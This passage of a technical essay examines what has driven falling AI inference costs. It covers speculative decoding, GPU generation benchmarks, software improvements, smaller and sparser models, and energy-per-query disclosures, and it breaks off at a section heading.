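DeepSeek's experience shows how much server load matters. Until 2026 it drafted only one token at a time in production, because fixed drafts of three or five tokens lowered total output when many users were active. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, which drafts up to five tokens but adjusts how many it checks at each step.

The draft model computes all five positions at once, which is fast but can produce nonsense. If "of course" and "no problem" are both plausible, independent guesses may combine into "of problem". DSpark therefore adds a small component that adjusts each guess to the token before it. Adding it raised the number of tokens per pass by 16 to 18% on three Qwen3 models.

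DSpark also estimates each token's chance of acceptance. If the estimates for a draft are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the third token has a 36% chance of counting, since the system must accept the first two as well. The scheduler ranks the drafted tokens of all users by these chances and looks for the cut-off that maximises

expected tokens per step × steps per second

It takes the second factor from a table of the server's speed at each batch size. When the GPU is lightly loaded, an extra token hardly slows the step, so even a doubtful guess is worth checking. When the GPU is saturated, each extra token lengthens the step proportionally. The best draft length is then zero, because a guessed token may be rejected while an ordinary token is always kept.

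In live traffic, DSpark raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's throughput by 51% at 80 tokens a second per user, and V4 Pro's by 52% at 35 tokens a second. That lowers the hardware cost per output token by about a third compared with one-token drafts. At higher speeds the gains were 661% and 406%, but Cheng and colleagues warn against treating these as typical because, as with the GB300, the old system could barely run at those speeds.

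DeepSeek produced these figures itself by fitting curves to production data, so differences in traffic could account for some of the gain. But the mechanism is plausible, and the company put the system into service two weeks after it released the V4 preview. Cheng and colleagues also report that cache memory and the number of waiting requests usually keep DeepSeek's batches well below the size that would saturate the GPU. Speculation can therefore save money even for a large provider.

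DeepSeek's 51% can't simply be multiplied by the factor of 1.7 to 2 from InferenceX, because DeepSeek's starting point already included one-token drafts.

### Slow adoption

Speculative decoding dates from 2022, but providers have been slow to adopt its better versions. In December 2025, LMSYS's *SpecBundle & SpecForge v0.2* (2025) reported that EAGLE-3 was still not widely used in the open-source community, partly because there were no good tools for training the drafters. By June 2026, engineers had built DFlash, the parallel drafter that DSpark is based on, into SGLang, according to LMSYS's *The next generation of speculative decoding* (2026). Speculative decoding, unlike paged caches, can therefore account for part of the fall in prices since 2025.

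Some systems still could not use speculative decoding in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, is too large for one B200 server, so operators can split its layers between servers. Quilici and colleagues report that vLLM could not combine this split with speculative decoding until shortly before their August tests, and that the B200 did very badly on the model as a result.

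## How much of a new chip generation's speedup comes from the chip?

The B200 did poorly on Kimi K3 because of missing software, though someone who saw only the benchmark might have blamed the chip. Comparisons between chip generations can also give the chip too much credit, because a new generation often arrives with a new number format, a bigger rack and newer software, and its maker can quote whichever speed makes the combination look best.

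NVIDIA's three recent generations of data-centre GPUs are Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. Hopper includes the H100 and H200, which usually come in servers of eight. Blackwell includes the B200, also sold in servers of eight, and the GB200, which puts the same processor in a rack of 72 called the NVL72. The B300 and GB300 are upgraded versions known as Blackwell Ultra. The newest rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 Rubin GPUs.

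### NVIDIA's claims for Blackwell

In 2024 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the GB200 rack would deliver up to 30 times the H100's inference performance. Patel and colleagues recall that their firm criticised the comparison at the time for setting a worst case for Hopper in 8-bit numbers against a reasonable case for the GB200 in 4-bit numbers. In October 2025 NVIDIA announced that Blackwell had cut the cost per token 15-fold from the previous generation. In March 2026 it claimed a 35-fold lower cost for the GB300 than for Hopper. According to AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026), the GB300 in that comparison used 4-bit numbers and MTP, while Hopper used 8-bit numbers.

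The October announcement also reports a much smaller gain for Llama 3.3 70B, which uses all its weights for every token. At 50 tokens a second per user, a B200 produced four times as many tokens as an H200. The model fits in one server, so a 72-GPU rack would add little speed. The specifications also allow a fourfold gain, since the B200 reads memory about 1.7 times as fast as the H200 and its 4-bit arithmetic is about 4.5 times as fast as the H200's 8-bit arithmetic.

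### What InferenceX measured

In February 2026, Patel and colleagues published InferenceX v2, a benchmark run on close to 1,000 GPUs. For each chip and model, they vary the number of simultaneous requests and record the highest throughput at each speed per user. They use random text of fixed length as prompts, turn prefix caching off, and use a set of school maths problems to check that fast configurations still give correct answers. The code and results are public.

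Their H100 baseline for DeepSeek R1 is a strong one, with separate pools for prefill and decode and wide expert parallelism. Even so, Blackwell's lead was larger than NVIDIA had promised:

| Tokens per second per user | Measure | Blackwell's advantage over Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | tokens per dollar | 9.7× |
| 75 | output per GPU, GB200 | up to 55× |
| 116 | output per GPU, GB200 in 4-bit | up to 98× |
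| 116 | output per GPU, GB300 in 4-bit | up to 100× |
| 116 | tokens per dollar | up to 65× |

The number format accounts for only a little of this lead. When the GB300 also ran in 8-bit, its maximum lead in output fell from 100-fold to 65-fold. If both maxima occur at similar speeds, the 4-bit format contributed a factor of about 1.5.

The rack contributes more at ordinary speeds. Each GPU in an NVL72 can send 900 GB a second to any of the other 71, while GPUs in separate servers typically exchange 50 to 100 GB a second. The faster links help when the operator spreads a model's experts over many GPUs to serve large batches. The GB200's nearly threefold lead over the B200 at 60 tokens a second per user almost disappears at 130, because the small batches needed at that speed fit on eight GPUs.

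On a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the GB200 rack cost more per token than the B200 at high speed. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists the GB200 at $5.92 per million tokens when each user gets 200 tokens a second, 175% more than the B200, with both running in 4-bit. The same page shows the GB200 costing 414% more than the B200 for Qwen3.5, but that gap is partly due to the number format, because the GB200 ran in 8-bit and the B200 in 4-bit.

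At around 116 tokens a second, then, the rack contributes little to the hundredfold lead and the format contributes a factor of about 1.5, so most of the lead must come from something else.

### Why the ratio grows with speed

Much of it probably comes from the H100 running close to the fastest speed it can offer, as the slower system did in MTP's 21-fold saving on the GB300. To illustrate, suppose the 30-billion-weight model from the earlier examples uses 8-bit weights on both chips and each user has a 0.4 GB cache. The B200 reads 8 terabytes a second from memory, 2.4 times as much as the H100. The table shows how many users one GPU can serve at each speed if memory reading is the only limit.

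| Tokens per second per user | Users on one H100 | Users on one B200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92 | 325 | 3.5× |
| 80 | 29 | 175 | 6× |
| 100 | 8 | 125 | 16× |
| 110 | 1 | 106 | 106× |

At 110 tokens a second per user, each step can take about 9 milliseconds. The H100 spends nearly all of that reading the weights, which leaves time to read only one user's cache. The B200 reads the weights in under 4 milliseconds and can spend the rest of the step reading caches. At this speed, a chip with 2.4 times the bandwidth therefore produces 106 times the output, without any change to the rack, the number format or the software.

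If both chips serve the same number of users, the B200 is 2.4 times as fast as the H100 at any batch size. With eight users on each chip, the H100 gives each user about 100 tokens a second and the B200 about 240. The B200 can therefore have both "106 times the output" and "2.4 times the speed" of the H100, depending on the comparison. An operator who sells each user 50 tokens a second cuts costs by far less than a hundredfold by upgrading.

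### Who tunes the benchmark

InferenceX is independent in that SemiAnalysis runs it and anyone can check the results. But NVIDIA gave SemiAnalysis access to the GB300 racks and every NVIDIA GPU in the test, and NVIDIA's engineers helped optimise the Blackwell and Hopper configurations. Dozens of AMD engineers helped with AMD's chips.

This makes the results a better guide to what a skilled operator can achieve. It may also favour newer products, since a vendor has more reason to tune a chip it is about to sell than one it sold three years ago. AMD has submitted results with separate prefill and decode pools for its MI355X but not for the older MI300X or MI325X. Patel and colleagues suspect that the older chips have unsolved software problems. Part of the MI355X's lead of up to tenfold over the MI300X may therefore come from the older chip's lack of software.

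AMD objects that NVIDIA's headline comparisons test chips in different operating modes. In the March 2026 comparison, NVIDIA used 4-bit numbers and drafted three tokens at a time, whereas AMD's default was one. AMD found that the MI355X had a lower cost per token than the GB300 at 60 or more tokens a second per user when both chips used 8-bit numbers and no drafting.

AMD is right that a comparison of chips should hold the mode fixed, but its choice of mode isn't neutral. AMD switched off a technique that makes tokens cheaper on both chips, left the GB300's 4-bit units idle, and compared the chips at fairly high speeds, although it writes that large racks help most at low speeds. With 4-bit numbers, AMD claimed a lead only over a GB300 running SGLang, not over one running NVIDIA's own TensorRT-LLM. A hardware buyer would compare each chip in its best mode, with the software available for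 it. By that standard, NVIDIA was well ahead when Patel and colleagues ran their tests, because AMD's software worked badly when operators combined 4-bit numbers with distributed serving.

### The claims for Rubin

In July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave published the first measurements of Vera Rubin NVL72. Running DeepSeek R1, the Vera Rubin rack produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack. Both racks had 72 GPUs and used 4-bit numbers, MTP, separate pools and wide expert parallelism.

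The difference lay in the age of the software. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, point out that the GB200 figures dated from 2025. They compared CoreWeave's Rubin results, which they had not verified, with their own July 2026 results for Blackwell:

| Tokens per second per user | Output per megawatt, against GB200 in 2025 | Output per megawatt, against GB300 in July 2026 | Times cheaper than GB200 in 2025 | Times cheaper than GB200 in July 2026 |
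|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 100 | under 3× at low speeds | about 2× | just over 2× at low speeds | about 1.5× |
| 150 | about 10× | | about 8× | |
| 200 | about 6× | about 4× | about 5× | about 3× |
| 300 | GB200 can't reach it | 5.4× | GB200 can't reach it | GB200 can't reach it |

The last two columns show roughly how much a year of software improvements lowered the cost of running the GB200. At 200 tokens a second, Rubin's cost advantage shrank from fivefold to threefold, so the GB200's cost must have fallen by a factor of about 1.7. The effect was larger at 150 tokens a second, where CoreWeave's comparison peaks. Rubin's advantage over a GB200 with up-to-date software should be between 1.5-fold and threefold at that speed, so the GB200's older software accounted for a factor of at least 2.7 in the original eightfold advantage.

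NVIDIA went further in August, claiming in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* 30 times the output per megawatt of the GB300 and a 35-fold lower cost per token for DeepSeek V4 Pro on SemiAnalysis' agentic benchmark. NVIDIA took these measurements itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed them. The comparison is at 160 tokens a second per user. The GB300 was probably near its limit at that speed, like the H100 in the example above, since SemiAnalysis lists it as unable to reach 200 on this workload.

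NVIDIA (2026) reports November results from MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, in which Rubin produced over ten times the output per kilowatt of the GB300. Both ran Kimi K3 at 50 or more tokens a second per user, counting the wait for the first token. According to a footnote, Rubin served 1,024 requests on 32 GPUs, or 32 per GPU, while the GB300 served 48 requests on 48 GPUs, or one per GPU. Rubin therefore produced about 1,294 tokens a second per GPU against the GB300's 46, a ratio of 28. The ratio falls to 11 per kilowatt because each Rubin GPU accounted for 2.5 times as much power. When both systems handled the same number of requests, Rubin was three to five times as fast for each user across three models. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but not yet Rubin's.

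Rubin's results in the older MLPerf Inference tests are much more modest. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* puts Rubin's lead over the GB300 at up to 3.7-fold, and vLLM (2026) reports that this figure comes from a model that reads images. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports a lead of 95% on what appears to be the DeepSeek R1 test.

### New software on the same chip

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of software is to compare results over time on the same chip and model. MLPerf makes this possible because companies submit results about every six months on largely the same tests. In an offline test, all requests are available from the start, so the system can use the largest batches that fit. In a server test, requests arrive over time and the system has to meet limits on how long users wait.

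The table combines results NVIDIA reports for MLPerf v5.1 (September 2025) and v6.0 (April 2026), Lambda's result for a small model, and Patel and colleagues' InferenceX runs.

| Chip | Test | Period | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | DeepSeek R1, server | 6 months | 2.77× |
| GB300 | DeepSeek R1, offline | 6 months | 1.68× |
| GB300 | Llama 3.1 405B, server | 6 months | 1.52× |
| GB300 | Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 6 months | 1.21× |
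| B200 | Llama 3.1 8B | 6 months | up to 1.09× |
| B200 | DeepSeek R1, InferenceX | 4 months | up to 2× |
| GB200 | DeepSeek R1, InferenceX | just over 1 month | 1.2× at maximum output |
| MI355X | DeepSeek R1, InferenceX | under 2 months | almost 2× |
| H200 | DeepSeek R1, InferenceX | 4 months | none |

The cloud company Nebius achieved the 2.77-fold gain, which would cut the hardware cost of a token by 64%. NVIDIA attributes the R1 gains to faster kernels, more kernel fusion and a better balance of work between GPUs. The server test's limits on waiting time made the improvement look larger than it would in offline work. In 2025 the GB300 produced half as many tokens in the server test as in the offline test, and by April 2026 it produced 82% as many.

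In the next MLPerf round, software increased speed by up to another factor of 1.6. NVIDIA has also announced larger gains over shorter periods, but under special circumstances. The cost of running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a B200 fell fivefold in two months, but in that time NVIDIA added speculative decoding, which alone tripled output at 100 tokens a second per user. NVIDIA also reports that about a month after its release, DeepSeek V4 ran up to five times as fast on Blackwell as it had initially, but the initial software was written in a hurry for a new model.

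### Why new chips gain the most

Patel and colleagues attribute the H200's flat results to excellent software support from the start and performance already close to the theoretical peak. Blackwell started further from its peak, partly because kernels tuned for Hopper's matrix instructions do not run on it and the early replacements were slow. The GB200 and GB300 also brought 4-bit arithmetic and the 72-GPU rack, which had no equivalent on Hopper and needed new kernels and communication software.

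The gain also depends on the model. The B200 gained at most 9% on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model of a familiar design that has no experts and doesn't need a rack of GPUs. Engineers had far more to improve with DeepSeek R1, which has many experts.

Software can hide most of a hardware improvement. Blackwell Ultra's specifications list 4-bit arithmetic 1.5 times as fast as Blackwell's, with no improvement in 8-bit arithmetic or memory bandwidth. But InferenceX measured speedups of only 1.1 times in 4-bit and up to 1.5 times in 8-bit. Patel and colleagues suspect that unfinished software is the cause. In a rare measurement of hardware alone, Lambda ran identical software on both chips. NAND Research's *MLPerf Inference 6.0* reports that Blackwell Ultra was 29% faster on gpt-oss-120b.

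Press coverage sometimes presents such numbers as comparable even though the gains have different causes. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* notes that NVIDIA's 2.7-fold gain in that round came from software on an existing chip, while AMD's advertised 3.1-fold gain came from a new chip.

### What the specifications and prices predict

Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour to own and run, compared with $2.36 for a GB300 and $1.84 for a GB200. The table shows the specifications vLLM lists for Rubin, divided by the increase in cost over the GB200.

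| | Rubin relative to GB200 | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly cost | 1.9× | |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 5× | 2.6× |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4× | 1.2× |
| Bandwidth between GPUs | 1.7× | 0.9× |

Some of these figures are uncertain. Ibarra and colleagues put the increase in memory bandwidth at 2.8-fold, which would be 1.4-fold per dollar. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), which separates specifications from marketing, lists a 1.6- to 5-fold increase in arithmetic over the GB300 as a claim by NVIDIA.

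The usual estimate is that hardware price-performance improves about 1.3-fold a year over the long run. GB200 racks entered service in early 2025 and Rubin racks in mid-2026, roughly a year and a half apart, so the trend predicts a gain of about 1.5-fold. Ibarra and colleagues found the same gain when they compared Rubin with a GB200 on current software at up to 100 tokens a second per user, the speeds most customers buy. However, Rubin's own software was only weeks old.

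The step from Hopper to Blackwell looks similar when judged by specifications and rental price. A B200 rents for about twice as much as an H100 and reads memory 2.4 times as fast, so it provides about 1.2 times the bandwidth per dollar. It does roughly 2.2 times as much arithmetic per dollar if 4-bit numbers replace 8-bit ones, and hardly more if they don't. InferenceX's 9.7-fold gain per dollar at 40 tokens a second is well above both the bandwidth and arithmetic gains. The rack explains part of the difference, and the H100's smaller batches probably explain much of the rest.

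Vendors can also keep part of the gain from a better chip by charging more for it. Patel and colleagues put NVIDIA's gross margin at 75%, which means it sells its chips for about four times what they cost to make.

### Dividing the credit

Even with good measurements, hardware and software gains can't be separated completely, because the size of each depends on the other. For example, in the September 2025 round of MLPerf's server test for DeepSeek R1, NVIDIA reported 556 tokens a second per GPU for the H200, a result MLCommons had not verified, and 2,907 for the GB300. Six months later the GB300 reached 8,064.

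The total improvement is 14.5-fold. The new hardware and its launch software first brought a 5.2-fold improvement, and later software brought a further 2.77-fold improvement. On a logarithmic scale, the later software accounts for 38% of the total.

If the H200 would have gained nothing from those six months of work, as in InferenceX, the order of the upgrades matters. An operator who updated the software first would have seen no speedup from it, then a 14.5-fold speedup from buying the GB300, so software's share would be zero. Taking logarithms does not settle the shares, because that method relies on each factor being the same size whichever comes first. The GB300 made the later software gains possible, but without that software its owners would have had only 5.2 times the output.

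In the offline results, the GB300 was 4.7 times as fast as the H200 at launch and 7.8 times as fast six months later. Its rated 4-bit arithmetic is around seven times the H200's 8-bit rate, which suggests that software engineers had brought the system close to the lead its specifications implied.

Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels, so it starts with more mature software than Blackwell did, and its early results should be closer to its limits than Blackwell's were. But it also has features that no tuned kernel used when Ibarra and colleagues wrote. One of them skips half the attention scores, and NVIDIA had not published how much that reduces accuracy. Feynman, the generation after Rubin, is a new architecture, so engineers will have to rewrite many of their kernels for it.

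## How much comes from smaller, distilled and sparser models?

Chip benchmarks hold the model fixed, but most of the steps down in the price of a given score were switches to a different model. A new model can be cheaper on the same GPU with the same software, because it changes how much the GPU has to read and calculate. A decode step takes as long as the slower of two things:

reading time = (weights read + users × cache read per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

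arithmetic time = users × 2 × active weights ÷ arithmetic speed

Active weights are the weights a model uses for each token. Developers have found ways to reduce every model-dependent term in these formulas, as well as the number of steps a task needs.

| Change to the model | What it reduces | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small model for longer | weights read, arithmetic | more training |
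| Distillation | weights read, arithmetic | needs a stronger model to learn from |
| Mixture of experts | arithmetic, and weights read in small batches | more memory for weights |
| Grouped-query and latent attention | cache size and cache reads | new kernels, possibly some accuracy |
| Sparse attention | cache reads, attention arithmetic | can miss relevant tokens |
| Shorter reasoning | tokens per task | can miss hard problems |

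### Training a small model for longer

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling law, which relates the loss to the number of weights (N) and the number of training tokens (D):

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. For a fixed training budget, the loss is lowest at about 20 training tokens per weight. That ratio leaves out the cost of using the model afterwards. A developer who expects heavy use can reach the same loss by training a smaller model on more text, which is known as overtraining.

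The table shows the trade-off if α and β are both 0.35, close to published estimates. All figures are relative to the Chinchilla optimum.

| Weights | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5× | 1.25× |
| 30% | 8.3× | 2.5× |
| 20% | 57× | 11× |
| 15% | 3,500× | 525× |

Halving the size of a model with 70 billion weights requires extra training, but the smaller model saves enough compute in use to offset this after about 2 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day. At that rate, the break-even point comes after about three weeks. Shrinking the same model to a fifth of its size would take about a year and a half to break even, and below roughly 14% of its original size, no amount of training text would make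 up for the reduction.

The best-known estimate of this exchange is from *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which concludes that a developer can typically cut inference compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much training compute. For overtraining alone, it puts the maximum at about a fivefold cut in inference compute for about 16 times the training compute, which is close to the 20% row above.

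Later work broadly supports the estimate. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) measured the exchange in the other direction. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million inference tokens instead of 111,300. That is about 14 times as many, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, though Ruiloba Portilla reports 1.4. The difference in inference compute is probably smaller still, since models with less training compute tend to be smaller and need less arithmetic per token.

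Developers have overtrained their models heavily. Meta trained the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, about 290 per weight, and Google trained Gemma 2 9B on about 890 per weight. Ruiloba Portilla finds that model size relative to the Chinchilla optimum has fallen by about 42% a year. That figure overstates the role of overtraining, because it includes only the active weights of mixture-of-experts models.

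Overtraining looks even better if a small model gets several attempts at each problem. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared models given the same compute for training and the same compute for answering. On a simple reasoning test, an overtrained model with 37 million weights had enough compute for about 27 attempts and solved 57.9% of the problems. The best Chinchilla-style model, with 901 million weights, had enough for one attempt and solved 18.4%. The overtrained models did better on all eight tests, and still did better after fine-tuning on the three that had training data. But a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, so a user would need some way to recognise the right answer. All the models had fewer than a billion weights, far fewer than most of the models that providers sell.

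### Distillation

Distillation reduces the same terms as overtraining, but the small model learns from a larger one. Ordinary text shows only one next token at each position. A larger "teacher" model can supply probabilities for every possible next token, which give the "student" much more information. A developer who doesn't have those probabilities can train the student on the teacher's written answers instead. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's written reasoning.

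It is hard to say how much distillation has lowered prices. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) names it as a cause of falling costs but gives no figure. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may explain why prices fell fastest at high benchmark scores, but did not test this.

Benchmarks may also overstate how capable distilled models are. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If so, part of the measured price decline comes from models that match an older model on the benchmark but not in other work. A model below a certain size probably can't be a good general agent, however well its developer distils it.

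An operator can limit this problem by using a small model only for questions it can handle. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) simulated a day's traffic of 80 million queries, divided between four small models on Apple computers and the much larger Qwen3-235B on an H200. A router that picked the right model 80% of the time reduced energy use by 64% and cost by 59%, compared with sending every query to the large model. The cost saving is probably overstated, because the price list used treats the smallest model as free.

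### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. Of OpenAI's two open models, GPT-OSS-20B has 21 billion weights and uses 3.6 billion per token, while GPT-OSS-120B has 117 billion and uses 5.1 billion. The larger model therefore stores 5.6 times as many weights but does only 1.4 times as much arithmetic per token. It also took nine times as much compute to train. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher at every inference budget.

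The saving is largest in prefill, because a large decode batch may need most of the experts anyway.

Gundlach and colleagues identified the open models with the lowest cost for a given GPQA Diamond score. At moderate and high cost, many of these were mixture-of-experts models, while dense models, which use all their weights for every token, were cheaper at the lowest scores. The researchers suggest that very small experts may not work well, and that routing and communication add too much overhead at small scale. The mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so better training data may account for some of their advantage.

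### Smaller caches

In the original attention design, every head stores its own keys and values. The size of the cache for each token is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Grouped-query attention reduces the number of key-value heads by letting several query heads share one. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, each with 64 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, which store key and value vectors of 128 numbers each. In a 16-bit format, its key-value cache takes 0.26 MB per token, compared with 2.1 MB if each query head had its own keys and values.

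DeepSeek introduced latent attention, which stores one compressed list of numbers per token in each layer. The model can derive the keys and values for all its heads from that list. In DeepSeek R1, the list has 576 numbers. Storing a separate 128-number key and value for each of the model's 128 heads would take 57 times as many. A kernel has to work directly on the compressed list, because expanding it in main memory would bring back most of the reads that compression avoids.

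Sparse attention leaves the cache in memory but reads less of it. A small component scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention layer reads only the best matches. If the model selects 2,000 tokens from a 100,000-token conversation, it reads 2% of the keys and values, plus the data needed for scoring. A simpler method, sliding-window attention, restricts some layers to the most recent tokens, so the system can delete the rest of those layers' cache.

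### A dense and a sparse model with equal scores

Qwen3-32B, a dense model, scores about as well as GPT-OSS-120B, a sparse model released a few months later in 2025. The scores below come from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, and the cache sizes are calculated from the models' published configurations. Half of GPT-OSS-120B's 36 layers use a 128-token sliding window, so only the other 18 add to the cache as a long conversation grows.

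| | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | 32.8 billion | 117 billion |
| Active weights per token | 32.8 billion | 5.1 billion |
| Cache per token, 16-bit | 0.26 MB | 0.04 MB |
| MMLU Pro (knowledge) | 77.9% | 78.3% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 56.5% | 55.3% |
| Average of four tests | 70.1% | 72.0% |

The sparse model does about a sixth of the arithmetic and has a seventh of the cache, but its weights take up 3.6 times as much memory. To compare their output, suppose both models run on a B200 with 192 GB of memory, with 8-bit weights and 4,000 tokens per conversation. We assume the router picks experts at random and memory reading is the only limit.

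| Users | Qwen3-32B, tokens per second | GPT-OSS-120B, tokens per second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 236 | 1,520 | 6.4× |
| 8 | 1,550 | 2,240 | 1.4× |
| 64 | 5,130 | 4,590 | 0.9× |
| As many as fit | 6,320 (151 users) | 20,500 (492 users) | 3.2× |

In theory, a single user gets the full benefit of sparsity. With 64 users, their tokens together need 87% of the experts, so the GPU reads about 100 GB of weights at every step and the sparse model is slightly slower. When the memory is full, the sparse model has higher total throughput because its small caches leave room for three times as many users, and each user gets about 42 tokens a second from either model.

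### Why sparse models need good serving

The saving from switching models therefore depends on the serving system. Replacing the dense model with the sparse one lowers the cost per token by 69% if the system can fill the memory, but raises it by about 12% if poor memory management limits the batch to 64 users.

The gain from better serving also depends on the model. Going from 64 users to a full GPU multiplies the dense model's output by 1.2 and the sparse model's by 4.5. Switching to the sparse model and filling the GPU together raise output fourfold. On a logarithmic scale, the switch accounts for about 85% of that gain if the serving improvement is counted first, and none of it if the serving improvement is counted second.

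Measurements on real hardware also show that sparse models benefit more from batching. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran three models on a B200, first with one query at a time and then with 64. They report correct answers per joule, from which we can work out the energy per query:

| Model | Active weights | Correct answers | Joules per query, one at a time | Joules per query, batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
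| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 57.5% | 6,450 | 550 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 59.5% | 8,240 | 740 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.1 billion | 71.3% | 10,600 | 540 |

When queries were run one at a time, the model with the fewest active weights used the most energy. It may have written longer answers, but kernel-launch overhead probably mattered too, since a B200 can read 5 GB in about 0.6 milliseconds. In batches of 64, GPT-OSS-120B used as little energy as the 8-billion-weight model and answered far more questions correctly.

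Models with very many experts need more than one well-filled GPU, so they use expert parallelism. Latent and sparse attention likewise save money only once someone has written kernels for them.

Early prices suggest that such savings can take time to reach customers. In August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found it on the marketplace OpenRouter at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, while Qwen3-32B cost $0.10 and $0.45. The sparse model, GPT-OSS-120B, cost a third to a half more, although it does a sixth of the arithmetic. The reason could be immature serving software, the larger memory it needs or a higher markup.

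### Fewer tokens per task

A model can also be cheaper to use if it needs fewer tokens to reach an answer. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at a high reasoning setting used about 43 million output tokens, while in December GPT-5.2 at a low setting used about 5 million.

That is almost nine times fewer tokens, but the cost fell only about threefold, from about $190 to about $70, because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. Willison gives its price as $14 per million output tokens, while o4-mini's was $4.40. GPT-5.2 may well be the larger model, in which case OpenAI gave up some of the saving per token to get shorter reasoning.

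Shortening a model's reasoning can reduce serving cost proportionally more than it reduces the token count. With ordinary attention and a short prompt, halving a long answer cuts its total cache reads to about a quarter. A shorter answer also frees its cache memory sooner.

Anthropic, too, made its models' reasoning more concise between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to Epoch AI. But the wider evidence doesn't show a general fall in tokens per task. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index at a fixed score falls at a median rate of 73-fold a year, and cites an estimate of 82-fold for the price per token. If models were reaching the same scores with far fewer tokens, the cost of running the index should have fallen faster than the price per token. The comparison is rough, since a different weighting of the same data gives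 anything from 27-fold to 32,000-fold a year.

### Accuracy per watt

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better models from that of better hardware. They measured accuracy per watt, which is the share of queries a model answers correctly divided by the power the chip draws. For each year, they paired the best model that could run on a local machine with the best local chip.

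| Year | Model | Chip | Correct answers | Accuracy per watt, relative to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 1.0× |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 2.3× |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 5.3× |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 of the gain in accuracy per watt to the models and 1.7 to the hardware. The model factor is the rise in accuracy from 23.2% to 71.3%. It shows that a newer model answers about three times as many questions at the same power, but it doesn't measure how much cheaper it has become to answer the questions that the 2023 model could already handle. Accuracy per watt also ignores how long an answer takes. When they divided accuracy by energy instead, the total gain was 18-fold. The model factor stayed at 3.1, and the hardware factor rose to 5.9 because newer chips also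 finish sooner.

Gundlach and colleagues cite the 3.1-fold gain as similar to their own estimate that non-hardware improvements cut costs about threefold a year. But the 3.1-fold gain took two years, or about 1.8-fold a year, and it measures accuracy at a given power instead of cost at a given accuracy. Estimates across the literature of how fast algorithms become more efficient differ even more, by an order of magnitude, according to Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

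## What do disclosures of energy per query credit for their gains?

A thinner profit margin lowers the price of an answer but not the energy it takes, so energy per query is a useful check on whether serving has become more efficient. It doesn't show what caused a gain, because newer chips, better software and smaller models all reduce energy use. Saad-Falcon and colleagues could separate some of these effects because they ran known models on known chips. Companies that publish figures for their own chatbots reveal much less.

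### What Google measured

Google published the most detailed disclosure, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It combined power readings from the company's machines with the number of prompts its Gemini chatbot answered. In May 2025, the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), slightly less energy than a television uses in nine seconds.

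| Part of the system | Energy per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Processors and memory of the host computers | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines, kept ready for traffic spikes and failures | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling, power conversion and other data-centre overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

The total leaves out training, external networks and users' own devices. Many earlier studies counted only the AI chips in a busy test system. To imitate that approach, Elsworth and colleagues counted only the chips in the tenth of data centres that used the least energy per prompt, and got 0.10 Wh. What a company chooses to count can therefore change its figure more than twofold.

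### The 33-fold fall

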